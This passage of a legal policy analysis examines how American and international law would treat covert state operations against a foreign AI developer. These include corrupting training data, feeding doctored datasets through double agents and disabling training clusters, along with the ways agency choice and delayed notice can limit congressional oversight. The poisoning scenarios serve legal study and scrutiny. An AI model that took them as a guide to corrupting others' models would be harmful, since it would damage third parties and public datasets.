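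An attacker would probably have to keep attacking to hold a rival back for years. Each attack would risk exposing the insider or software flaw that made it possible, and the rival would learn what to guard. After Stuxnet, according to the update quoted by Dawn, Iran took steps that probably reduced further damage. An AI developer could do the same by isolating its training systems, watching its staff more closely and spreading its work across more sites.

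## Authorisation and oversight under American law

Who may approve a secret operation against a foreign AI programme depends largely on which agency carries it out and how the government's lawyers classify it. If they classify it as covert action, the president must approve it in writing and notify the congressional intelligence committees, normally beforehand. If they classify it as counterintelligence or a military activity, a lower official may be able to approve it, and other members of Congress may hear about it only afterwards. A private company cannot lawfully carry out such an operation on its own.

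### The covert-action statute

Until 1974, no statute required presidents to tell Congress about covert action. When Dwight Eisenhower authorised the CIA to organise a coup in Iran in 1953, Congress had no committee dedicated to overseeing such work, according to *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022). Congress enacted the present law in August 1991 in response to the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. President George H. W. Bush had blocked a nearly identical bill in November 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

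The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action by its aim of influencing conditions abroad and by its concealment, regardless of method. Secretly corrupting a Chinese developer's data to slow its research would fit the definition, but secretly copying the data would not, because the law exempts activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence.

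Before a covert action begins, the president has to determine in a finding that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The law sets five conditions:

- The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president can decide orally, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
- It cannot approve something that has already happened.
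- It must name every agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it.
- It must state whether outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private group beyond American control, will play a significant part.
- It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any federal statute.

No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president issues the finding, although officials may plan one and gather intelligence on whether it is feasible. In its 1991 report on the legislation, the Senate Intelligence Committee explained that the word "identifiable" was meant to prevent vague objectives and reasons invented after the fact. A finding whose only objective was to keep America ahead in AI would fit poorly with that intention, though it is hard to see who could challenge it in court.

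The bar on breaking statutes does not cover every law. According to the committee's report, some laws do not bind the CIA because they apply only to another agency's programmes or to private citizens. The Justice Department took this view of the Neutrality Act, which forbids people in the United States to launch private military expeditions against countries at peace with it. The committee wanted "intense scrutiny" of any such case. The bar also does not cover international law, so it does not by itself stop a president from approving an operation that breaches American obligations to other states.

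The president normally has to report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, he can limit the report to what is often called the Gang of Eight: both parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He has to give them written reasons for the restriction, and the other committee members receive a general description. Within 180 days he must either let all the committee members see the finding or explain again why he will not.

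The law also allows for cases in which the president gives no prior notice. He must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In 1986 a Justice Department memorandum concluded that this phrase left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell them. Both committees rejected that reading. President George H. W. Bush told them that he expected to give notice within a few days but might withhold it for longer under his constitutional powers. The Congressional Record shows that Congress kept the phrase in 1991 while stating that it did not accept the memorandum. A cyber operation can be over in hours, so a president who relied on this provision could finish one before any legislator knew of it.

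Even with full notice, the committees cannot veto an operation. The Senate committee said the main purpose of prior notice was to let the committees advise the president, in place of the public debate that usually precedes a major foreign policy step. Congress can refuse to pay for an operation, but that takes time.

The president must also report to Congress significant changes to an operation and significant new undertakings under an existing finding. To decide what is significant, he must consider the risk to life, the cost and the likely diplomatic damage if the operation became public. If a finding approved tampering with a rival's training data, the CIA could not then destroy the rival's power transformers without further notice. This rule would limit the arrangement Harris and Harris propose, in which cyber operators make some urgent decisions themselves. A finding could approve such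 a programme in advance, but the president would still have to notify Congress of each major new step.

### The exception for traditional counterintelligence

The statute does not define the "traditional counterintelligence activities" it exempts. Running a double agent against a foreign intelligence service clearly qualifies, since agencies were doing it long before 1991. An operation like the Farewell deception, aimed at both spies and factories, is harder to classify. A CIA lawyer could describe it today as deceiving spies. A lawyer for one of the committees could reply that it was meant to influence economic conditions abroad, which is part of the definition of covert action. The committee's lawyer would have the better argument if the planners had chosen the defective products for the harm they would do to Soviet industry.

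The word "traditional" is also ambiguous, because it could mean old methods or old aims. Letting a thief steal doctored model weights is a new version of something counterintelligence officers have done for generations. Destroying the servers a foreign service uses to break into American labs has the aim of counterintelligence, but there is much less history of it.

As Williams explains in *(Spy) Game Change*, agencies running an operation within this exception still have a separate duty to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including significant ones they are about to undertake. But the president does not have to sign anything, and nobody has to state in writing which foreign policy objective the operation serves.

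The SECURE Act would have added disruption, among other activities, to the statutory definition of counterintelligence. This might have enlarged the covert-action law's exception for counterintelligence, because the definition and that law are both in the National Security Act, and a new meaning in one would naturally carry over to the other. An agency that wanted to destroy a spy service's servers without a presidential finding could have argued that Congress had defined this as counterintelligence.

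There are stronger reasons to think the exception would have stayed much the same. The bill, as the House Intelligence Committee reported it, left the covert-action law alone, so counterintelligence would still have had to be "traditional" to be exempt from the finding requirement. The bill also didn't change what counterintelligence is directed against, and a Chinese company's own research is neither spying nor sabotage. The executive branch already uses a broad definition, because Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, has since 2008 defined counterintelligence to include activities to "deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" foreign spying. The new verbs would therefore have helped agencies in a few borderline cases, such as the attack on the servers, without exempting sabotage of a rival's AI programme.

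The bill might have had more effect through the powers it gave to a new counterintelligence director. Agencies would have had more reason to label an operation counterintelligence if that label had allowed an official below the president to order it.

The existing definition of counterintelligence is not limited to spying by governments, so a company that stole model weights could already be a target even if no state had directed the theft. Whether sabotaging that company would count as "traditional" counterintelligence is a separate question.

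### Military activities and cyber operations

The statute also exempts "traditional military activities" and routine support for them. *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law* (Chesney, 2013) argues that this exemption depends less on history than the word "traditional" suggests, because Congress and the Bush administration negotiated a fairly objective test. Military personnel must command and carry out the activity, and it must relate to open hostilities that are under way or anticipated. Hostilities count as anticipated only if the president or the defence secretary has authorised planning for them. But this test appears only in the reports that accompanied the law, and Chesney doubts that everyone in government knows of it or accepts it.

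Stuxnet illustrates how the authorisation required for the same operation can depend on which agency runs it. Chesney thinks such an operation could have qualified as a traditional military activity if the armed forces had run it, since the Pentagon had quite possibly received authority to plan for a war with Iran. But he cites the journalist David Sanger's account that Robert Gates, then defence secretary, insisted on moving the programme from military command to the intelligence agencies. President Obama therefore had to review and renew a set of findings.

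The military exception has long worried the intelligence committees. The Pentagon calls some of its secret work "operational preparation of the environment", meaning steps that make a later military operation easier. In 2009 the House committee complained that the Pentagon applied this label to work with even the slightest link to a distant, theoretical operation, and that overuse had made the distinction between military and intelligence work "all but meaningless". DeVine reports that the committee raised the same concern in 2016.

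In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, Congress nevertheless widened the exception by counting clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities even where no fighting is taking place. The legislators who negotiated the act complained that doubts about the covert-action law had restricted the Pentagon to cyber operations it could conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to it. They saw no reason to prohibit secret military activity online while allowing it on land, at sea and in the air.

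The president or the defence secretary must authorise such an operation, and it must form part of an approved military plan, deter or defend against attacks on American networks, or support military information operations. Corrupting a model that the Chinese armed forces meant to use for targeting would fit these purposes fairly easily. Slowing a commercial lab that had attacked nobody would fit them badly, although the provision on military plans also covers operations carried out "as directed by" the president or the secretary, and a lawyer could read that phrase broadly.

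Congress also requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Broadly, an operation is sensitive if it targets a country that American forces are not openly fighting and the Pentagon sees at least a medium risk of side effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. Covert actions are exempt because they have their own notification rule, which involves different committees.

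A president can impose stricter approval rules on the military than Congress does, or relax them. In 2018 President Trump replaced President Obama's directive with a classified one that reportedly let the defence secretary approve more cyber operations without going to the White House. Congress sometimes intervenes too. The defence act for fiscal 2026 forbids spending money to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

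An intruder who can read a dataset can often change it too, so any agency's computer operation may begin as espionage, which needs no finding, and end as sabotage. The test for espionage is the operation's primary purpose, but Chesney points out that the law does not specify when to judge this, or whether to judge it again as the operation develops. Williams would treat more intrusions as covert action from the start, including some whose main purpose is collection, because their effects are hard to predict. That would be a sensible rule for operations against a rival's training data. It would take some of the president's time, but officials would not have to decide in the middle of an operation whether they now needed his signature.

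### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents have revised, makes the CIA the lead agency for covert action. In peacetime, another agency may conduct a covert action only if the president determines that the other agency is more likely to achieve the objective. The order has the FBI coordinate counterintelligence inside the United States and the CIA coordinate it abroad, and it forbids the CIA to take on internal security functions. The FBI would therefore normally run an operation to protect a lab in California, even if the operation concerned Chinese officers whom the CIA had been following for years.

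The order also forbids anyone working for or on behalf of the US government to engage in assassination, a term it does not define, and bars intelligence agencies from asking others to do what it prohibits. Successive administrations have held that the ban does not cover lawful killing in war or in self-defence, and have defended strikes on terrorists on those grounds. Neither argument would plausibly cover killing a civilian researcher for her skill at training models. But a president can change an executive order without asking Congress, so the ban is a weaker protection than a statute would be.

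The order requires each agency to handle information about Americans under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Agencies must use the least intrusive techniques feasible when they collect inside the United States or against Americans abroad. Where the police would need a warrant, the Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. These rules protect permanent residents and most American companies as well as citizens. They therefore cover an AI lab and most of its staff, including many of the foreign-born researchers whom a counterintelligence officer might want to watch.

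Another provision of the order restricts placing a controlled insider in a lab. Nobody may join or take part in an American organisation on behalf of an intelligence agency without disclosing the connection to suitable officials there, except under procedures approved by the Attorney General. Even then, the person may not try to influence what the organisation does, unless the FBI is conducting a lawful investigation or the organisation consists mainly of foreigners and acts for a foreign power. The FBI could probably run the kind of stake-out Begoum describes, with or without the lab's knowledge. Outside those two exceptions, an agency that used its insider to steer the lab's research would break the order.

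### Why a laboratory may not hack back

A lab that traced its stolen weights to a server in China might want to break in and delete them. This is called hacking back, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime. The Act forbids entering a computer without authorisation and taking information from it, or intentionally damaging one by sending it code or commands. It defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity of data, so it covers corrupting a training set. It applies to computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. It has no exception for self-defence or for recovering stolen property, but it does exempt the lawfully authorised work of law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

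The prohibition makes practical sense. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a company that struck back might damage a hospital or a university. It might also blame the wrong country or disrupt an investigation it didn't know about. China could prosecute the company's employees and might treat the intrusion as an act of the United States.

Bills introduced in the House in 2017 and 2019 would have loosened the law by letting victims enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes, such as identifying the attacker. Neither passed, and even these bills would not have let a company destroy someone else's data.

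A lab has much more freedom on its own systems. It can close accounts, plant decoy files and change the answers its model gives. A copier might argue that deliberately spoiled answers are a transmission that damages its computers. This argument appears to be untested in court, and it looks weak when the copier requested the answers itself, probably in breach of the lab's terms.

The intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in May 2026 would bar intelligence agencies from giving intelligence or other support to a private group's offensive cyber operation. An agency could still provide support if the group were working on its behalf, under its authority and supervision, or if the president had authorised the operation in some other way. The bill defines an offensive operation broadly, as any activity in cyberspace that affects a system the group does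 not own or lawfully operate, along with preparations for that activity.

This clause would restrict the agencies without legalising hacking back. An official could not quietly give a lab the address of a Chinese server and leave the lab to hack it. But the exception for presidential authorisation is open-ended. It implies that a president might license a private attack, but does not specify what law would permit this or whether anyone would have to tell Congress. The bill does not amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a company that relied on such a licence would take a considerable legal risk.

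The same bill would give labs more help from prosecutors and investigators. It would treat any enterprise based in China as an arm of a foreign state under economic espionage law. In a case like Linwei Ding's, the government could then rely on his intent to benefit a Chinese company without connecting him to Beijing. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to exchange threat information with AI developers, including information on distillation and sabotage.

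### One corrupted dataset and four sponsors

Suppose a Chinese company is collecting examples of good reasoning for the last stage of a model's training. Someone in the United States wants to slip in several thousand subtly wrong examples to make the finished model perform worse, and wants nobody to know who did it. The legal position depends on who sponsors the operation.

| Sponsor | Who approves | Who in Congress is told | What the law bars |
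|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | The president, in a written finding | The intelligence committees, normally beforehand | Spending before the finding; any breach of the Constitution or an applicable statute |
| Cyber Command | The president or the defence secretary | The defence committees, within 48 hours afterwards if the operation is "sensitive" | Operations outside military command or the purposes Congress listed |
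| FBI, through a double agent | FBI and Justice Department officials | The intelligence committees, if the activity is significant | Using the counterintelligence exception for what is really covert action |
| A company acting alone | Nobody can | Nobody | The whole operation, if it involves entering or damaging the developer's computers |

The CIA's legal position is the clearest. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that poisoning an adversary's training data fits the covert-action law well, with the CIA or another intelligence agency in the lead and the Pentagon providing technical help. But he is writing about military models that recognise vehicles or interpret a battlefield, and he recommends that planners avoid systems that support civilian infrastructure. The law has no such limit, so a president could sign a finding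 against a company that makes chatbots if he could name a foreign policy objective the operation was necessary to support.

Cyber Command could make the same changes to the files with only the defence secretary's approval. Its lawyers would have to connect the operation to one of the purposes in the 2019 act, which would be easy if the company worked for the Chinese armed forces or had helped to attack American networks. Otherwise, a finding would be safer, because the operation would look like an attempt to influence China's economy that had been labelled as military.

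Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer asks an American engineer for training data, the engineer secretly reports this to the FBI, and the bureau lets her hand over a set doctored with false examples. The bureau's own officials would approve this under the Attorney General's guidelines, and they might need agreement from Justice Department lawyers for anything that would otherwise be a crime. If the bureau's aim is to keep the officer's trust and learn whom else he is recruiting, this is traditional counterintelligence. If the officer is only a courier and the real target is the company's model, the operation is covert action and needs the president's signature. The handover would look the same in either case, so the bureau's records of its purpose would matter a great deal.

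A company that broke into the developer's computers and changed the files would be committing a crime, even if the developer had stolen from it. The law would be less clear if the company put the false examples on its own public website for the developer to collect, because it would not have entered anyone's computer. If the company worked under the CIA's direction, it would be taking part in a covert action, and the President's finding would have to cover the operation.

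Any of the three agencies that copied a dataset collected from the internet would have to follow its procedures for handling Americans' information, because the dataset probably contains writing by Americans. If the dataset was public, American developers might also use the false examples. The law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, opinion or media. This prohibition depends on intent, so it would not apply merely because an American chatbot had learned some of the errors.

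### How well secret oversight works

The most serious criticism of this system is that the committees depend for information on the people they are supposed to check. In 1986 William Casey, the CIA director who had approved the Farewell deception, promised to notify the Senate committee before an operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), he reportedly made this promise several months after Reagan signed a secret finding authorising missile transfers to Iran. Congress learned of those sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them.

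Members who do learn of an operation cannot ask an outside AI researcher whether the CIA's technical claims make sense, or explain their objections to voters. In 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich voted against the intelligence bill, partly because of certain classified activities that they could not describe. Wyden had offered two amendments on such activities. The chairman ruled that the amendments had missed a deadline, and the committee upheld him nine to eight. Wyden said he could not remember a similar refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. He also objected that the bill would end Senate confirmation for the CIA's general counsel, who gives legal advice on secret operations.

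Defenders of the system can reply that much of its value comes before Congress is told about an operation. Chesney notes that a president who has signed a finding cannot later deny knowing about the operation, which encourages the White House to weed out risky proposals. Several departments usually comment on a draft finding, and those with something to lose can argue for changes. The committees also have influence through the budget. Congress cut off money for the Nicaraguan rebels in 1984, and although Reagan's officials evaded the ban, this led to prosecutions and to the stricter law of 1991. Full public debate would make most of these operations impossible, so without secret oversight the realistic options may be to run them with no oversight or not to run them at all.

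The reply is persuasive about operations that receive a presidential finding, but it does not help with those that never receive one. A president can often choose between the CIA and Cyber Command, and the choice determines which committees hear of the operation and when. In its 2026 report the Senate committee complained that separate military and intelligence compartments for space programmes impede oversight. AI operations could easily have the same problem. The NSA might gain access to a developer's network to collect intelligence, and Cyber Command, which has long shared a commander with the NSA, might then use that access to spoil a training run. The intelligence committees would know about the intelligence collection and the defence committees about the sabotage. Congress could correct this by requiring notice to both sets of committees whenever an operation is meant to damage a foreign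 AI programme.

The committees would still find it difficult to judge results. Analysts disagree about how much Stuxnet achieved, even though they have inspectors' figures, and there are no inspections of Chinese training runs. The agency that sabotaged a training run would probably be the committees' main source on the results, and it would have strong reason to judge them favourably. The committees could ask for a second estimate from analysts who had no part in the operation.

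### Ministerial authorisation in Britain

Britain relies more on ministers and less on the legislature than the United States does. Under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a secretary of state, usually the Foreign Secretary, can authorise the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) or the signals agency GCHQ to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. The authorisation, which normally lasts six months unless the minister renews it, removes liability under British criminal and civil law. An American finding cannot do this because it may not authorise a breach of any federal statute. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 usually requires a minister and a senior judge to approve a warrant before an agency hacks equipment to obtain information, but section 7 does not require a judge's approval in advance. An independent commissioner reviews section 7 authorisations afterwards.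 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee generally examines operations only once they are over, so a British minister could approve the corruption of a foreign dataset without first telling any member of Parliament outside the government.

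## What international law permits and forbids

A presidential finding can make a secret operation lawful under US law without making it lawful under international law. No general rule of international law forbids espionage or sabotage by name, so lawyers look at an operation's effects and, on some views, at how the operators gained access. In peacetime, the United States would almost certainly break international law if it wrecked the power supply of a Chinese data centre. It might not break any rule if it secretly corrupted a small part of a Chinese company's training data, though China and many other governments would disagree.

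### Espionage and sabotage

Most states spy on one another, prosecute the foreign spies they catch, and avoid discussing whether their own spying is legal. Broeders and Kavanagh (2023) write in *Shades of Grey* that states generally understand international law to permit intelligence-gathering, but that this understanding is increasingly challenged.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar view. The manual is not binding, but governments and scholars often use it as a starting point. According to interface's *Cyber Red Flags*, the manual's experts agreed that customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they have a legal duty to, does not prohibit espionage in itself. They added that espionage becomes unlawful if it involves an unlawful step. If spies crashed a hospital's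 network to reach a lab's files, for example, their intention only to copy the files would not be a defence.

Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' most senior lawyer, writes in *Intelligence Wars* (2026), a post on the blog Articles of War, that international law does not prohibit sabotage either, or even clearly define it. But sabotage is harder to defend than spying. States tolerate spying partly because each wants information about the others, and because copying a file leaves the owner's copy intact. Neither reason applies to destroying the file. Sabotage can also be unlawful without a specific rule against it. International law has no special rule about arson, but a state whose agents burned down a foreign factory would clearly have broken the law.

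### The use of force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. A state may use force on another state's territory only with that state's consent, with UN Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence against an armed attack.

The ban on the use of force covers any weapon, including software, if the effects are serious enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) treats it as beyond dispute that an operation causing physical harm to people or property can qualify. In a 2024 position paper, reprinted in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, Austria counts a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Austria gives the example of a cyberattack that severely damages a power station on which much of the population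 relies and causes a blackout for several hours.

Governments disagree about whether to count harm that is not physical. Buchan reports that a growing number would count an operation that disabled networks or altered or deleted data, if its effects were comparable to those of a traditional attack. He thinks this makes sense because states now depend so heavily on computers. But this wider test is hard to apply to AI. A company's loss of three weeks of training may cost more than a damaged substation, yet few people would call it an attack on the country.

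State practice has done little to clarify the test. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machinery, but no state had said so when the legal scholars Corn and Jensen considered the question in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

A poisoned model could also cause physical harm long after the operation, for example if its developer, unaware of the poisoning, sold it to an airport and it caused two planes to collide. Buchan notes that lawyers have paid relatively little attention to whether a state must intend such harm, or how directly it must cause the harm, for the operation to count as a use of force. An agency that only wanted to slow a chatbot company might therefore not know in advance whether it risked breaching the UN Charter.

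To claim self-defence, a state must face an armed attack that is under way or imminent, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. "Armed attack" is usually taken to mean a particularly serious use of force, such as one that causes significant deaths or substantial destruction. The United States does not distinguish armed attacks from other unlawful uses of force, and claims a right to defend itself against any of them. By the same reasoning, China could respond with force to a small act of American sabotage, provided the sabotage counted as a use of force.

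A rival that trains a powerful model has not attacked anyone, and a capability it might gain later is not an imminent attack. The rival might fail to build superintelligence, or might never use it against the United States. A president might still argue that waiting would be dangerous, because a state with superintelligence could disable American defences without warning.

The nearest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel said it had acted to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A strike on a commercial data centre would be harder to justify, since most of the centre's work is peaceful. Claiming self-defence also makes it hard to keep an operation secret, because a state has to report its defensive measures to the Security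 Council immediately.

### Non-intervention

The rule of non-intervention forbids states from coercing one another on matters each is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system and foreign policy. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied this test in 1986 when it ruled against American support for rebels in Nicaragua. A government's plans for its AI industry are surely among the matters the rule protects. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asserts that every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development.

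The main dispute is about coercion, which Austria describes as compelling a state to act, or to refrain from acting, against its will. On a narrow reading, secret sabotage is not coercive, because a state can't feel pressured by something it doesn't know about. If the sabotaged company blames its own engineers, for example, the government carries on with the same policy. Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) that data poisoning is not coercive because it leaves a state free to choose its policies.

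On a broader reading, a saboteur coerces a state by taking away its ability to carry out a policy, whether or not the state notices. This reading has some appeal, because otherwise a saboteur could avoid the rule against intervention by being stealthy. But under it, almost any serious damage to a country's industry could count as intervention.

The purpose of an operation may matter more than its method. An agency that spoils one model to keep it out of Chinese missiles is not obviously dictating China's AI policy. Sabotage under MAIM, however, aims to make a rival abandon its bid for AI dominance, which is close to the textbook definition of coercion. Delaying China's progress towards superintelligence, as Harris and Harris propose, would be intervention on the broader reading, but perhaps not on the narrow one if China never found out.

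### Corn and Jensen's argument

Corn and Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data that China uses to develop AI. They think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. They also think that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention. That largely rules out countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach. An American operation would therefore have to be lawful in its own right.

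They think some operations could be lawful. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and they think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to force. Whether it amounted to intervention would depend on the result the United States intended. If the United States corrupted the data to dictate China's actions, or to deprive China of a decision that was China's to make, this could be coercion. The data's source and its value at that stage of development would also matter. They warn that states have provided few examples, if any, from which to judge. They conclude that "carefully crafted" operations that involve neither force nor coercion might break no rule. They say they are not advocating such operations, only pointing out that international law does not exclude them.

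This modest conclusion is reasonable as far as those two rules go. Their historical example of sabotage outside wartime is less helpful. German agents destroyed war supplies in New York harbour in the Black Tom explosion of 1916, but that was almost 30 years before the UN Charter banned the use of force.

More recent sabotage is weak evidence too, because the states responsible usually deny it or say nothing. Kurosaki cites the ICJ's reasoning in the Nicaragua case that breaking a customary rule weakens it only if the state claims a right to act as it did, and a government that secretly sabotages its rivals makes no such claim.

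Sovereignty is a more serious problem. In their article, Corn and Jensen treat non-intervention as the main restraint on operations short of force and do not discuss sovereignty as a separate rule. Their longer Lieber Institute chapter covers sovereignty, countermeasures and necessity, and its abstract reaches the same conclusion about carefully limited poisoning. But some governments would consider the operation unlawful as soon as the Americans entered a Chinese network.

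### Sovereignty

Sovereignty gives a state authority over its territory and the people and equipment in it. Governments accept this principle, but they disagree about whether a cyber operation can break international law just by infringing sovereignty, without amounting to a use of force or intervention.

Kurosaki describes a range of positions on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to networks in another state is a violation, whatever its effects. Most Western governments, in line with the Tallinn Manual, accept that sovereignty is a rule but look for physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with the work of government before finding a violation. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet. The United States has said that a cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances", without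 committing itself to sovereignty as an independent rule.

*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that the exception for harmless spying has become very hard to defend now that the African Union, with 55 member states, has rejected it. Kurosaki also believes that customary law is moving towards the strict view. The law may be moving that way, but custom depends on what states do as well as what they say, and many states still break into foreign networks. The strict view is therefore a serious legal position but probably not yet settled law.

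Austria's position is especially relevant to AI because it covers companies. It treats sovereignty as binding and says that cyber espionage, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations", may violate it. The word "may" leaves room for exceptions, but according to a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, it is unclear which harmless intrusions Austria would exclude, or why. Kurosaki asks why hacking an AI developer's training systems should be any different from hacking a chipmaker, and there is no obvious reason. Under Austria's approach, copying a Chinese lab's model weights might well be unlawful, and it would be hard to argue that secretly altering the lab's data was any more lawful.

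China's stated view is more restrictive. *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* calls sovereignty legally binding and says that no state may enter another's infrastructure without permission. It also condemns cyber espionage and the theft of important data. China's 2026 position paper adds that no country should sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, and it counts energy and defence technology as critical infrastructure. China would therefore reject Corn and Jensen's conclusion for any operation that involved a break-in. By the same standard, a Chinese intelligence service that stole an American lab's model weights would also be acting unlawfully.

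China is among the states most often accused of such intrusions, and it makes similar accusations itself. In March 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), the Chinese delegation at the United Nations accused the United States of large-scale cyber espionage and of attacks that endangered Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has shown much respect for a rule against unauthorised access.

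The American position preserves the freedom to spy, but, as Kurosaki points out, it also leaves the United States with no clear basis for calling it unlawful when a foreign service copies an American lab's weights or poisons its data. Corn and Jensen's argument has the same drawback, because if carefully limited poisoning of Chinese data breaks no rule, China can lawfully do the same to American data.

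The legality of poisoning could depend on the method. If an American agency put misleading pages on an American website and a Chinese company collected them, the agency would not have entered a Chinese network. Even France and the African Union might then find no violation of sovereignty, so this is probably the legally safest kind of poisoning. Sabotage could also involve a third country, because some Chinese developers rent computing power abroad. Sabotaging a data centre in Malaysia, for example, would raise the question of Malaysia's sovereignty as well as China's.

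### Countermeasures and stolen AI secrets

A state may take countermeasures only to make another state stop breaking the law and repair the harm, not to punish it. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and they should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally give the other state notice of its plans and ask it to stop. Austria accepts that urgent cyber countermeasures may go ahead without notice, but it does not accept preventive ones. It says a state cannot justify planting "logic bombs" (hidden destructive code) in foreign networks before anyone has broken the law.

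Stealing AI secrets could justify countermeasures only if a state was responsible and the theft broke international law. The public evidence of state responsibility is thin. Prosecutors failed to connect Linwei Ding to Beijing, and the developers that Anthropic accused of distillation are commercial firms. Their conduct would count as China's only if the Chinese government had instructed, directed or effectively controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. A break-in by the Ministry of State Security would clearly be an act of China, but the United States would have to prove that the ministry did it.

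The United States would also find it awkward to argue that such a theft is unlawful. If it adopted a position like Austria's, it would expose its own spying to the same complaint. Reminding China of its own stated view would embarrass Beijing but would not prove that the rule exists. The 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama helps little because it was a political commitment, not a treaty.

A state might also be responsible for failing to stop private thieves. Austria and China both say that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for cyber operations that violate another state's rights. Suppose American officials told China about a gang using servers there to steal model weights, and China refused to investigate. The United States could call that refusal a breach of this duty, but it would first have to argue that the theft violated American rights. It has also declined to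 accept that the duty is legally binding.

Even after a proven breach, few of the operations that advocates propose would qualify as countermeasures. If Chinese intelligence were copying weights from an American lab, disabling the servers it was using would fit the purpose of countermeasures well. Poisoning an unconnected company's models for two years would not, because it would do little to stop the theft, and keeping the operation secret would remove any pressure on Beijing to change its conduct.

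The United States could still expel diplomats or impose sanctions. Lawyers call such acts retorsion when they are unfriendly but lawful. It could also run double agents against the service responsible, which needs no special justification on the traditional view of espionage.

### Necessity

Necessity is the excuse that best fits an operation against China's own research, because a state can plead it even if the other state has done nothing wrong. But breaking an international obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the danger cannot plead necessity, and necessity cannot excuse a prohibited use of force.

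The main difficulty is deciding how certain and how close the peril must be. Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, citing environmental dangers. In 1997 the ICJ rejected the plea because the dangers were too uncertain. But the court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable.

Someone who believed that superintelligence would escape human control could base an argument on that passage. But experts disagree too much about the danger for a court to call it certain. It would also be hard to show that sabotage was the only way to prevent it while the two governments could still negotiate. And the United States has contributed to the danger, since its companies are leading the race. The plea would be more plausible if Washington had stopped its own companies from doing the work it was sabotaging in China.

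### Four operations against one company

Suppose an American agency gets into the network of a commercial Chinese AI developer in peacetime. It could do one of four things:

- copy the company's model weights and research notes;
- alter a few thousand training examples so that the next model performs slightly worse;
- shut down the training cluster for three weeks without damaging the chips;
- use the data centre's controls to cause a fault that wrecks a transformer, which also supplies nearby homes.

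| | Copying files | Corrupting data | Disabling the cluster | Damaging the power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a use of force? | No | Very unlikely | Disputed | Yes, if the damage is significant |
| Could China respond in self-defence? | No | No | Probably not | Possibly, if the operation killed people or caused substantial damage |
| Is it a prohibited intervention? | No | Possibly, if the aim is to control China's AI policy | Possibly, on the same condition | Possibly, on the same condition |
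| Does it violate sovereignty? | Yes on China's view; perhaps on Austria's; not under the Tallinn Manual | Yes on China's view; disputed under the Tallinn Manual | Probably, wherever sovereignty is a rule | Yes, wherever sovereignty is a rule |
| Could it be a countermeasure if China broke the law first? | Yes, if it helped to stop the breach | Possibly, but secrecy and lasting damage count against it | Yes, if it was proportionate and brief | No, if it was force |
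| Would necessity excuse it? | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No, if it was force |

The United States could not claim self-defence for any of these operations, because the company's research is not an armed attack.

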